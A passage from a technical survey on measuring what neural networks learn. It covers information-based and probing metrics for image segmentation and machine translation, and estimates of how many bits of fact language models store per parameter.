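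Counting the patterns that are active inside each object's box might not reliably measure what a detector has learned about that kind of object. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) found that some patterns are not tied to one place in the image, so a pattern active on a patch of a bicycle could depend on its rider.

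## Segmentation: every pixel is a target and neighbouring pixels repeat each other

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image. In a street photograph, the classes might be road, sky, wall and tree. The network outputs class probabilities for each pixel, and the usual loss adds up the code lengths of all the labels.

Segmentation classifies every pixel, but the pixels all belong to one image and pass through one network. This causes problems for each of the main classifier metrics.

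### Every region is part of the task

The baseline for knowledge points is the average entropy of an irrelevant background. In the street photograph, however, the network has to label the road, the sky and the wall, so no cells count as background and the average is undefined.

In BraTS 2017, a collection of brain scans, three classes are types of tumour tissue and the fourth is background. The background class isn't irrelevant, because recognising healthy tissue is part of finding a tumour. The air around the head comes closest to an irrelevant region, but as a baseline it would mainly show that the network uses the part of the scan that shows the head. Monteiro, Pawlowski and colleagues (2020) masked the air out in *Stochastic Segmentation Networks* because it made their calculations unstable.

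The average over the whole image is always available, but using it as the baseline gives a higher count to networks that use the image unevenly. Suppose a network uses all 256 cells of a grid equally, so that each has an entropy of 1. No cell is below the average, so the count is zero. If another network ignores half the cells, and these have an entropy of 2 while the rest have an entropy of 1, the average is 1.5 and the 128 cells it uses all count as knowledge points.

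An untrained network of the same design could also serve as the baseline. A cell would count if training had lowered its entropy by more than $b$. In the linear case described earlier, a cell's entropy depends on its share of the layer's total squared sensitivity:

$$s_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad H_i = \text{constant} - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln s_i$$

With $b = 0.2$, a cell counts if its share has grown by a factor of more than $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.49. The shares add up to 1, so if they were equal before training, at most 67% of the cells can count. A network that learned to use every cell equally would get no points. This baseline therefore measures how training redistributed the layer's sensitivity rather than how much the network learned in total.

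Comparing one region with another has a similar limit, because the result depends on which region is the baseline. If the average entropy is 1.0 for the road, 1.4 for the wall and 2.0 for the sky, the road and the wall both count when the sky is the baseline, only the road counts when the wall is the baseline, and nothing counts when the road is the baseline. The result measures how heavily the layer uses one region relative to another, not how accurately the network labels either region. A clear sky contains little detail, so the network may tolerate a lot of noise there and still label it perfectly.

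### Neighbouring labels repeat each other

Code length needs no background, but the usual segmentation loss treats the labels as independent. Suppose an image has 512 by 512 pixels and a trained network saves 0.5 bits per label compared with a reference model. The total saving appears to be 131,072 bits. But suppose the labels never change within blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and Alice and Bob know where the blocks are. Bob can then fill in a whole block from one label, so Alice needs to send only 4,096 labels. At 0.5 bits per label, the true saving is 2,048 bits, 1/64 of the apparent saving.

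The reference model must use the blocks too. With two equally likely classes, it needs 262,144 bits if it ignores the blocks and 4,096 if it uses them, while the trained network needs 2,048. The network would seem to save 260,096 bits if the reference ignored the blocks, but nearly all of that saving would come from neighbouring labels matching, which can be predicted without looking at the image.

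Real label maps have no fixed blocks, so a model has to learn how the labels depend on each other. Monteiro and colleagues trace the usual loss to two assumptions: the image completely determines each pixel's logits (the scores that the network converts into probabilities), and each label depends only on its own logits. They drop the first assumption and have the network predict a normal distribution over all the logits in the image, in which the logits of different pixels can be correlated.

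For 512 by 512 pixels and two classes, the full covariance matrix of this distribution would have about 275 billion entries. The researchers therefore restrict it to

$$\Sigma = PP^T + D$$

where $P$ has one row per logit but only a few columns, and $D$ is zero except on its diagonal. With ten columns, as in their medical experiments, about 5.8 million numbers are enough. To calculate the probability of a label map $y$ with $S$ pixels, they draw $M$ random logit maps $\eta^{(m)}$ and take an average:

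$$p(y|x) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\prod_{i=1}^{S} p(y_i|\eta_i^{(m)})$$

The labels are still independent within each draw, but one draw can mark a whole region as tumour and the next can mark it as healthy. The negative logarithm of the average is a code length for the complete map. It tends to be too high when $M$ is small, because it may be that no draw resembles the true map.

In one small artificial example, a line of 21 pixels has its first seven always on and its last seven always off. The middle seven are either all on or all off, with equal probability. A model that treats the pixels as independent needs 7 bits for the middle section, but a joint model needs only 1. Monteiro and colleagues measured log-likelihoods equivalent to 7.03 bits for the independent version of their model and 1.34 bits for the joint version. The joint version stayed above 1 bit partly because the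 ideal covariance is infinite and they had to stop training before the numbers overflowed.

They also tested the method on lung scans in which four radiologists had outlined possible nodules. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap of two areas divided by the sum of their sizes. When trained on all four sets of outlines, the joint version had an average Dice score of 43.6% and the independent version 37.0%. Sample diversity, which is zero if all the predicted maps for an image are identical, was 0.609 for the joint version and 0.007 for the independent one. The radiologists' own outlines had a diversity of 0.399, so the joint version may have exaggerated their disagreement.

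On the brain scans, the joint model matched the radiologist's outline of the whole tumour about as well as an ordinary network (88.0% to 88.7%, against 88.2%), but its range of predictions was closer to the annotations. None of these scores is a code length, so the line of 21 pixels remains the clearest evidence in bits. *Flow Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (2025) extends the approach with flows, learned transformations that turn simple random values into complex patterns. These let the model represent more complicated dependencies between pixels.

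### Skip connections carry information past the deep layers

Metrics based on a layer's features face a further difficulty in the U-Net, a standard design for medical images. *SAUNet* (2020) describes the U-Net as an encoder followed by a decoder. The encoder repeatedly reduces the resolution of its feature maps to gather information from a wider area, and the decoder enlarges the maps again. At each resolution, a skip connection copies the encoder's map and attaches it to the decoder's.

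A U-Net's skip connections supply detail that the small feature maps in the middle of the network have lost. In a comparison on small, tightly packed shapes, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports a mean IoU of 0.943 for a U-Net and 0.870 for a network without skip connections. A metric applied only to the middle of the U-Net would miss the detail that the network uses to draw boundaries.

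Lee and Bajić (2021), in *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets*, studied a U-Net with 23 layers, whose skip connections run from layer 1 to 20, 3 to 17, 5 to 14 and 7 to 11. Layer 9 is near the bottom, and four other features bypass it on their way to the output. To account for everything that reaches the output, a researcher would have to measure these layers together:

| Layer of interest | Layers to measure together |
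|---|---|
| 9 | 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 |
| 12 | 1, 3, 5 and 12 |
| 15 | 1, 3 and 15 |
| 18 | 1 and 18 |
| 21 | 21 alone |

Measuring them together creates a new problem, because layer 1 determines the features of every later layer. The set for layer 9 therefore contains exactly as much information as layer 1 alone, and its mutual information with the labels can't show what the deeper layers contribute. Noise-based entropies would also mostly reflect layer 1, even if the decoder uses little of what it receives, because layer 1 probably reacts to nearly every pixel. Setting a tolerance on the predicted label map, as suggested for regression, would avoid this but would measure the whole network instead of one layer.

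Lee and Bajić estimated mutual information one layer at a time. Their network labels each pixel of a 128 by 128 image as cell nucleus or not, so there are $2^{16{,}384}$ possible masks, far too many to estimate probabilities from 670 images. They sorted the masks into 64 clusters, which limits the mutual information to 6 bits. A different number of clusters would change this limit, so they use the values only to compare layers.

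After 10,000 epochs, layer 11 had about 1.5 bits of information about the masks, while layers 14, 17 and 20 had about 3. In a network without skip connections, a later layer can't contain more information about the target than an earlier one. The rise after layer 11 is therefore consistent with skip connections bringing information back. However, Geiger's review showed that such estimates also depend on the geometry of the features.

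Lee and Bajić used the estimates to predict which connections the network could do without, then tested the prediction by removing them. Layer 17 had reached about 3 bits after around 1,000 epochs, so the connection from layer 1 to layer 20 seemed unnecessary from then on. Layer 14 reached the same level later, which suggested that the network could also manage without the connection from layer 3 if it trained for longer. Without the first connection, the network reached its best accuracy after 2,000 to 3,000 epochs, just as the full network did. With both removed, it needed about 8,000. When they also removed the connection from layer 5 to layer 14, it did not reach that accuracy within 10,000 epochs. These results are good evidence that the measurements can guide network design, though they come from one small dataset.

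Some segmentation networks don't have this problem. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision*, DeepLabV3 has no skip connections and DeepLabV3+ has one. Comparing the deepest layers of DeepLabV3 and a U-Net would therefore understate what the U-Net uses.

### Heat maps for segmentation

Seg-Grad-CAM was an early attempt to explain individual predictions. Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, adapted Grad-CAM, which explains one class score for a whole image. They replaced that score with the sum of the class's logits over a chosen set of pixels $\mathcal{M}$:

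$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_c^k A^k\right), \qquad \alpha_c^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{M}} y^c_{ij}}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

Here $A^k$ is a feature map with $N$ positions, and $\alpha_c^k$ is the average effect of its values on the chosen logits of class $c$. The set $\mathcal{M}$ can be one pixel, one object or the whole image.

Vinogradova and colleagues tried this on a U-Net trained on street scenes. For the class "sky", the heat map was strongest on a tree. The tree belongs to another class, but its outline may help the network find the edge of the sky. This is another reason not to treat other classes as irrelevant. The method shows only a location, and the paper contains no quantitative test.

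The heat map can also highlight places too far away to have influenced the chosen pixel, because each weight applies to an entire feature map. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) traces this kind of inaccuracy to Grad-CAM and proposes a corrected version.

*Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025) states a stricter requirement, that the contributions in a heat map should add up to the class's logit. Such a map divides up a score rather than an amount of information. Adding 5 to every class's logit changes the total to be divided but leaves every probability the same.

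Few-shot segmentation networks find a new kind of object in an image after seeing a few annotated examples. *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design* (2025) maps the parts of the examples that a prediction relied on and identifies the example that contributed most. Matches to the examples' marked background count as negative. These maps, too, show only a location.

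### Promptable models

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines whatever object a user indicates, for example with a point or a box. Each prompt divides the image into the requested object and the rest, so researchers could calculate knowledge points for that prompt, but the count might be unstable. *Prompt Engineering in Segment Anything Model* (2025), a survey, reports that moving a point slightly can change the resulting mask drastically. It adds that nobody has systematically modelled how prompts affect SAM's attention and thereby the mask.

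SAM's training used no class labels, so it was unclear whether its features distinguish kinds of objects. *Segment Anything* (2023), which introduced the model, compared masks with similar features and found some similarity in their shape and meaning. This was an informal inspection of a few examples, with no quantitative measurement.

In *SANSA*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2025) tested SAM 2, the successor to SAM, which can also follow objects through a video. A linear probe trained to predict each pixel's class from SAM 2's unchanged features reached a mean IoU of 65.8%. They then added small trainable modules to SAM 2 and trained them on other classes. This raised the probe's score only to 69.2%, but it raised the few-shot segmentation score from 28.9% to 57.5%. They conclude that SAM 2 already contained much of the class information, mixed with details useful for tracking. The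 probe measures the amount of class information as a score rather than in bits. Running the same probe on an untrained SAM 2 would show how much of the 65.8% is due to training.

SAM 3 accepts a written description of an object, which *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) describes as a shift from spatial interaction to semantic inference. In *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026), Liang, Wang and colleagues (not the group behind knowledge consistency) tested whether such models understand the descriptions. They edited 2,146 images and paired each with a correct and a misleading prompt. In one image, a cloud had the shape of an aeroplane, so "cloud" was correct and "real airplane" was misleading.

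SAM 3 accepted 21.2% of the misleading prompts, and its mask nearly always overlapped the edited object. The rate was 10.3% when the edit changed an object's surface pattern, 7.9% when it changed the surroundings and 66.3% when it changed the material. Grounded SAM 2, which combines SAM 2 with a separate text-prompted detector, accepted 94.5%, although it outlined correctly described objects almost as well as SAM 3 (60.3 against 65.4 for mask quality). A good mask is therefore weak evidence that a model has correctly identified the object it outlined.

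Liang and colleagues measure the rate of errors in a model's behaviour, not how much information it stores. A model that rejected every prompt would make no such errors, so the rate is informative only together with the results for correct prompts.

*SegCompass* (2026) comes closer to counting what is inside a network. Its model reasons in text about a question before it outlines the answer in an image, and a sparse autoencoder converts the model's features into 65,536 values. More of these values were active for patches on the requested object than in the background. The paper also measures how well the most active patches cover the object, which shows where the activity is. The count depends on the threshold for calling a value active, and a high count may only mean that the object has more visual detail than its surroundings.

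## Machine translation: two inputs and many correct outputs

A typical translation network has an encoder, which reads the source sentence and produces a feature for each word, and a decoder, which writes the translation one word at a time. (Most systems work with tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words.) The decoder predicts each word from the source sentence $x$ and the words it has already written. For a translation $y$ with $T$ words, the probabilities multiply:

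$$p(y|x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t|x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The code length of the translation is therefore the sum of the code lengths of its words. Unlike the usual segmentation loss, this sum accounts for dependencies between neighbouring outputs, because each word's probability depends on the earlier words.

However, the total mixes knowledge of the target language with knowledge of how the source constrains the translation. An English speaker can guess that "agreement" follows "The two sides have reached an" without seeing the source sentence, but needs the source to know that "Thursday" follows "The next meeting is on".

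### Subtracting a language model

Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues (2020), in *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it*, separate the two kinds of knowledge with the help of a language model, which predicts each word of the translation from the earlier ones without seeing the source. They call their measure cross-mutual information (XMI):

$$\text{XMI}(S \to T) = H_{\text{LM}}(T) - H_{\text{MT}}(T|S)$$

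Here $H_{\text{LM}}(T)$ is the language model's average code length for a target sentence, and $H_{\text{MT}}(T|S)$ is the translation model's. XMI is computed with fully trained models on sentences they have not seen, so unlike prequential coding, it does not measure how quickly the models learned.

Suppose a translation has 20 words and the vocabulary has 32,768. The code lengths might be as follows:

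| Model | Bits per word | Bits for the sentence | Saving over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every word | 15 | 300 | |
| Language model | 5 | 100 | 200 |
| Translation model | 2 | 40 | 60 |

Knowledge of the target language saves 200 bits, and knowledge of how the source constrains the translation saves 60. A network that wrote fluent German but ignored the source would save 200 of the 260 bits, or 77%, even though it couldn't translate. Reporting the two savings separately avoids this problem.

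The 60 bits also depend on the quality of the language model. Let $\epsilon_{\text{LM}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{MT}}$ be the extra bits that the two models need because their probabilities are imperfect. Substituting the true entropies plus these extra bits into the formula gives

$$\text{XMI}(S \to T) = I(S;T) + \epsilon_{\text{LM}} - \epsilon_{\text{MT}}$$

A better translation model raises XMI, but so does a worse language model. If the 60 bits consist of 70 bits of true mutual information, plus 10 for the language model's errors and minus 20 for the translation model's, then using a language model with only 2 bits of error would lower XMI to 52, even with the same translation model. To make the comparison more meaningful, Bugliarello and colleagues gave the language model the same design as the translation model's decoder.

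### Results for 21 European languages

Bugliarello and colleagues trained 40 translation systems, one for each direction between English and 20 other languages. They used text from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, and kept only sentences available in all 21 languages, so every system translated the same content. This left 190,733 sentences for training and 2,000 for testing.

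They compared XMI with BLEU, a common score that measures how many short word sequences in a system's output also occur in a human translation. BLEU scores are not comparable across target languages, because one language may need five words ("I will have been programming") where another needs one. XMI doesn't count matching words, and its code lengths are totals for whole sentences, so languages that use fewer words gain no advantage. These are some of the results:

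| Direction | Language model (bits) | Translation model (bits) | XMI (bits) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English, average | 154.2 | 57.3 | 96.9 | 43.5 |
| Out of English, average | 159.6 | 57.5 | 102.1 | 38.7 |
| Finnish to English | 154.2 | 62.0 | 92.1 | 38.2 |
| English to Finnish | 158.6 | 60.6 | 98.0 | 30.5 |
| English to Greek | 163.7 | 52.7 | 111.0 | 45.5 |
| English to Spanish | 159.3 | 51.3 | 108.1 | 50.2 |

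Translating into English seems easier when measured by BLEU, but XMI shows that translating out of English is slightly easier on average, which gives the paper its title. The two measures agreed well when English was the target language throughout, which made the BLEU scores comparable.

The title claims more than the figures support. The translation models needed almost the same number of bits in both directions, 57.3 and 57.5, so nearly all of the 5.2-bit difference in XMI comes from the language models. True mutual information is the same in both directions, so the difference must come from errors in the models, by the formula above. Bugliarello and colleagues acknowledge that XMI mostly highlights the models' shortcomings. One possible cause is that a language model trained on 190,733 sentences learns less about a language with many word forms than about English.

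They also looked for properties of the languages that predict XMI. They found no significant evidence that translating into a language with many word forms is harder. The clearest predictor was the ratio of distinct words to total words in the source text, which had a correlation of −0.52 with XMI.

### When one model does both jobs

A single large language model can provide both code lengths. Researchers would measure the probability it assigns to the translation after an instruction such as "Write a German sentence", and then after the same instruction together with the source sentence. Both code lengths would come from the same weights, so differences in design or training data could no longer distort the comparison. But the probabilities the model assigns when given a source sentence may still be inconsistent with those it assigns to German sentences in general.

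The instruction without the source has to name the target language. If it doesn't, and the model assigns equal probability to 16 languages, identifying the language takes 4 bits. The instruction with the source would then appear to save those bits through knowledge of translation.

A source sentence also reveals the topic. Suppose a German sentence takes 70 bits to encode on its own, 55 given a different English sentence from the same speech, and 30 given its actual source. The source saves 40 bits, but a model could save 15 of them just by recognising the topic. Only the other 25 depend on the particular source sentence, so a different sentence from the same speech is a useful additional reference.

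Memorisation can instead make the test understate how well a model translates. Europarl has been public for many years, so web text used for training may include its translations. If the model can complete a German sentence from its first few words, providing the source sentence saves hardly any bits. The test therefore needs recent translations that were not in the training data.

Even without memorisation, the source saves fewer bits when the language model is stronger. If training reduces the code length from 100 to 70 bits without the source and from 40 to 30 bits with it, XMI falls from 60 to 40 bits, even though the model has improved at both tasks.

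### Several correct translations

The German sentence "Er hat gestern angerufen" can be translated as "He called yesterday", "He phoned yesterday", "Yesterday he called" or "Yesterday he phoned". A test set usually contains only one of them. If a model gives each a probability of 0.2, encoding the version in the test set takes 2.32 bits, although the model gives a total probability of 0.8 to correct answers. Encoding the fact that the translation is one of the four takes 0.32 bits. The other 2 bits specify which one the translator chose.

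BLEU has a similar problem. "He phoned yesterday" and "Yesterday he called" don't share a single sequence of two words.

Subtracting the translation model's bits from a language model's solves part of the problem. Suppose the language model needs 30 bits for each version. It then needs 28 bits for all four together, because their combined probability is four times that of a single version. The translation model saves 27.7 bits whether researchers use one version (30 − 2.3) or all four (28 − 0.3). The extra bits for choosing between correct translations cancel out when both models divide their probability between those translations in the same proportions.

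It doesn't cancel out if the translation model strongly prefers one correct translation. Suppose it gives "He called yesterday" a probability of 0.77 and each of the other three 0.01. The total is still 0.8, but the saving is 29.6 bits if the test set contains the preferred version and 23.4 if it contains another. If translators choose all four equally often, the average is 24.9 bits, about 2.8 less than for a model without a preference. This loss is fair if the purpose is to predict what translators write, but it penalises a harmless preference if the purpose is to measure whether the model understood the German sentence.

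Adding up the probabilities of all correct translations would remove the penalty, but nobody can list every correct translation of an ordinary sentence. A sentence with five places that each allow three acceptable wordings has 243 versions, and a choice between two word orders doubles this to 486. The set likelihood for object detectors also adds up many possibilities, but the possible matchings follow directly from the boxes, whereas someone has to judge whether each translation is correct.

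The 57 bits that remained in the Europarl tests therefore combine what the models did not know with what the translators were free to choose. One translation per sentence is not enough to separate the two. Comparisons between models on the same test set are safer than comparisons between languages, because some languages may allow more freedom in word order or wording.

### How much each word depends on the source

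Code length measures how many bits the source saves, but not which source words a prediction relied on. Knowledge points are poorly suited to identifying those words because a source sentence has no irrelevant background, as nearly every word affects some part of the translation. Researchers could choose a different background for each output word, but a 23-word translation would then need 23 optimisations and 23 decisions about which source words are irrelevant.

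Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, avoid the need for a background by using layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that also served to explain numeric predictions. They divide up the score of the most likely next word and count only positive contributions. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a neuron, the first receives 75% of the neuron's relevance, the second 25% and the third nothing. Part of the relevance passes from the decoder to the encoder and from there to the source words. At every step $t$,

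$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{target}) = 1$$

where $R_t(\text{target})$ is the share of the words already written.

Voita and colleagues mainly tested a model trained on one million English-French sentence pairs. The source's share fell as the translation grew longer, and it dropped sharply at the token that marks the end of the translation. They suggest that as the translation grows, there is less doubt about which source words to use next, and fluency matters more.

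They then replaced the beginning of the translation with the beginning of an unrelated French sentence. The source's share dropped at all later positions, even when the unrelated part was only one token long. This fits a failure called hallucination, in which a model writes a fluent sentence that has little to do with the source. Models trained on more data relied more on the source, and their source contributions were concentrated on fewer words.

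In the same test, the model used the source more and concentrated on fewer source words when it continued its own translation instead of the human one. Voita and colleagues suggest this is because a model's own translations are simpler, with fewer rare words and less reordering. How much a model seems to use the source therefore depends partly on which of several correct translations researchers give it.

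These shares can't measure how much a model knows, because they add up to 1 for any model, including an untrained one. For the first word, the source's share is always 1 because there are no earlier target words. But if that word is "The", a language model might give it a probability of 0.25 and the translation model 0.5, so the source saves only 1 bit.

*An Empirical study of Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2023) later applied the approach to systems that learn without pairs of translated sentences.

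### Probes for grammar

Translation models are not explicitly trained on grammar, but they may learn it because it helps them translate. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) tested this in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* They trained translation models on TED talks, froze the weights, and then trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict each word's part of speech from the model's features for that word.

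The probe reached 80.31% accuracy on tags checked by people for an Arabic–English model that treated each word as a unit, and 93.66% for one that built its word features from letters. Arabic attaches its definite article to the start of a noun and marks many plurals with endings, so a word's letters help identify its tag. The letter-based model also translated better, with a BLEU score of 28.4 compared with 24.7.

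Adding a second encoder layer improved translation from Arabic to Hebrew, but the probe predicted grammar more accurately from the first layer than from the second. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that the first layer mainly represents the structure of words and the second their meaning. If so, the second layer's lower score doesn't mean that it has learned less, and a general measure of knowledge can't rely on one grammatical property.

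They also trained a model to reproduce Arabic sentences in Arabic. It did this almost perfectly, but its features were worse for predicting grammar than those of the translation models. Copying a sentence requires keeping information about every word, but translating it also seems to require organising that information so that the probe can use it.

A probe might also succeed on an untrained network, so none of these scores has a natural zero. *DeepBase* (Sellam, Lin and colleagues, 2018) compared trained and untrained versions of an English–German translation model with two encoder layers. The paper's program, also called DeepBase, measures how closely a network's neurons match rules written by a user, such as "this word is a verb". Its scores for the different parts of speech had a correlation of 0.84 with those from Belinkov and colleagues' program, although the two programs had to run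 on different translation models.

Probes on the untrained network could detect full stops but almost none of the more abstract features. The result for full stops is unsurprising, because a full stop always enters the network as the same list of numbers, even before training. On the trained network, the probes were much better at detecting verb forms, numbers, adverbs and phrases. This difference between the two networks is better evidence of learning than the trained network's score alone.

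Sellam and colleagues also counted the neurons that the probe used for each feature. In one layer, it used 372 for verbs, 62 for conjunctions such as "and", and 9 for punctuation. A simple property may need only a few neurons, so these counts don't show that the network contains more knowledge about verbs than about punctuation. The counts also depend on how strongly the probe's training penalises using more neurons.

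### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe can also score highly because it learned the grammar from its own training examples. If the features identify each word, the probe can memorise that "table" is usually a noun. It would then score highly even if the network had learned nothing about nouns.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can memorise. They used random tags, the control task that Voita and Titov later adopted. A probe that has memorised the tags can do well even on new sentences, because most of their words also occur in its training data. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. These are results for the first layer above the word vectors in ELMo, the language model that Voita and Titov also used:

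| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes had nearly the same accuracy on the real tags, but the large one was much better at memorising. Belinkov and colleagues' probe typically had a hidden layer of 500 neurons, so its accuracy may also reflect a good deal of memorisation.

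Memorisation can also affect comparisons between layers. On the next layer of ELMo, the linear probe had slightly lower accuracy (96.6%) but higher selectivity (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the lower layer makes it easier to identify each word. The same may be true of the translation encoders, where the first layer also had the higher accuracy. A control task on the encoders' features would show whether this explains the difference.

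Voita and Titov proposed scoring the probe by its prequential code length instead, which is longer if the probe has to memorise thousands of separate words than if it can find a simple rule. On the layer where Hewitt and Liang obtained the results in the table, the code for the real tags was 53 times shorter than a code that gives all 45 tags equal probability, while the code for the random tags was only 10 times shorter. Across the ten probe designs that Voita and Titov tested, code lengths were stable, but the conclusions suggested by accuracy depended on the design. Researchers who use code length therefore don't have to look for a probe of the right size.

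The two methods can still disagree about which layer is better. In Voita and Titov's tests, selectivity favoured the second layer above the word vectors (7.9) over the first (5.6), but the code for the real tags was about 20% longer on the second layer, which favours the first. Code length measures how easily a probe can learn the tags from the features, whether or not word identity helps, while selectivity subtracts accuracy that memorisation could explain.

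Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue against limiting the probe. If the aim is to estimate the mutual information between the features and the tags, the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however large it is. They also point out that the features can't contain more information about the tags than the sentence does, because the network calculates them from the sentence. If the network gives every sentence different features, the features contain exactly as much.

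As with the information plane, mutual information could then be the same before and after training, because an untrained encoder can also give every sentence different features. Training can still make the information easier to use, which is what code length measures.

Pimentel and colleagues therefore compare the features with a control, a vector that identifies the word but contains no information about its context. For parts of speech, BERT's features gave a higher estimate than the control in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, they gave a higher estimate in all eleven, but by no more than 12%. The word alone is often enough to guess its part of speech, so tagging is a fairly weak test of what a network has learned about sentences.

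*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a further objection to control tasks. It questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone, since the features may also help. Its probe adds a prompt to a language model instead of training a separate classifier on the features. The probe's accuracy on random tags was 74.48%, only 19.80 percentage points lower than on real ones, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison. Other tests in the paper had suggested the opposite.

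Researchers still use both approaches. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) used random tags as a control for part-of-speech probes, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) used code-length probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a way to judge whether a probe's success reflects the features.

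### Neurons in a multilingual translator

Probes test for properties that researchers chose in advance. TX-Ray instead records which inputs activate each neuron most strongly, so researchers can see how that set of inputs changes when the network learns a new task. A neuron that responded mainly to nouns during one task might respond mainly to verbs after the next.

In the master's thesis *Understanding and Analyzing Model Robustness and Knowledge-Transfer in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Saxena (2020) applied TX-Ray to a network that first learned to reproduce English sentences and then to translate English into German, French and Spanish in turn. Trained this way on only 40,000 sentence pairs, the network translated better than the baselines, which suggests that some of what it learned for one language helped with the next.

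Saxena also removed neurons according to how strongly they responded to the test sentences. Removing them made translation worse and made the network forget more of the earlier languages. This shows that the removed neurons contributed to translation, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge they contained. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons would provide a baseline for the damage. Comparing code lengths before and after removal, with and without the source sentence, could show whether the network had lost knowledge of the target language or of how to translate into it.

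## Counting stored facts in language models

Most of the methods described so far measure knowledge that a network can apply to new inputs. Language models also store facts that no pattern predicts, such as a person's birthday, and counting these facts measures knowledge in the third sense. This approach is the furthest from image classification because it needs no image, background or class label.

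### Synthetic biographies

Nobody knows how many bits of fact a normal training text contains. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) therefore trained models on the biographies of invented people. Each person has a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. A program draws the values at random from fixed lists, such as 300 universities and 263 employers, and turns them into English sentences. The employer determines the place of work, so the place adds no information. The other attributes and the person's pronoun allow $S_0 \approx 2.1 \times 10^{14}$ combinations, or $\log_2 S_0 = 47.6$ bits per person.

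Suppose a model with $P$ parameters (weights and other adjustable values) has trained on $N$ people, whose names come from $N_0$ = 160 million possible names. Let $p_1$ be its average loss on a name and $p_2$ its average loss on all the values for one person, both in nats. The number of bits per parameter is

$$R = \frac{N}{P}\left[\left(\log_2 N_0 - \frac{p_1}{\ln 2}\right) + \left(\log_2 S_0 - \frac{p_2}{\ln 2}\right)\right]$$

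The second term is a saving in code length. Guessing evenly among all combinations takes 47.6 bits per person, while the model takes $p_2/\ln 2$ bits. The saving ranges from zero for even guessing to 47.6 bits for perfect recall. The first term is also a saving, but even a perfect model can't predict whose biography comes next, so its loss on a name is at least $\ln N$. The most it can save by learning which names exist is therefore $\log_2(N_0/N)$ bits.

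With a million people, each name accounts for 7.3 bits, and perfect recall amounts to 54.9 million bits. If a model with 20 million parameters still needs 10 bits per person for the values, it has stored 44.9 million bits, or 2.2 bits per parameter. The words around the facts, such as "was born on", don't count.

Unlike information transfer, this measure uses the training examples themselves, because memorisation is exactly what it should count.

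Allen-Zhu and Li trained slightly modified GPT-2 models (an early OpenAI language model design) with 1 million to 0.5 billion parameters on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. Each fact appeared 1,000 times, usually in different wording. The best models consistently stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When the data contained at most 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of it.

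The result depends on the training. With 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the text described other people, each appearing too rarely for the model to learn about them, the capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of up to 20 at 100 exposures. Adding a special marker at the start of each useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

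Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits barely changed the capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. The result also depends on which parameters are counted. Allen-Zhu and Li left out the parameters for tokens that never occur in the biographies, so the smallest standard GPT-2 has 88 million parameters in their count instead of 124 million. Counting all 124 million would lower this model's capacity from 2 bits per parameter to 1.4.

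They also predict that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. They extrapolated this from models with at most 500 million parameters.

A low loss on the training sentences doesn't guarantee that a model can answer questions about them. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore trained the models further on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models could answer most of the questions about facts they had stored, though accuracy fell by a factor of about 1.2 for models at the limit of their capacity. Models trained on only one fixed biography per person stored nearly as many bits, but earlier work had shown that such models could use almost none of these facts to answer questions. Two models with similar bits per parameter can therefore differ greatly in how many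 of their stored facts they can use to answer questions.

Other researchers have since used the biographies to compare network designs, as in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025). A later part of the original series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), points out that the main drawback is having to train models of many sizes on datasets of many sizes.

### Why another study found 3.6 bits

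Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, report about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their aim was to separate memorisation from generalisation. A model that gives the correct value of $2^{100}$ may have stored it, or it may have learned to multiply. They therefore compare the trained model $\hat\theta$ with a reference model $\theta$, which represents the general patterns in the data. For a text $x$, the memorised information is approximately

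$$\text{mem}(x) = \log_2\frac{\max\{p(x|\hat\theta),\,p(x|\theta)\}}{p(x|\theta)}$$

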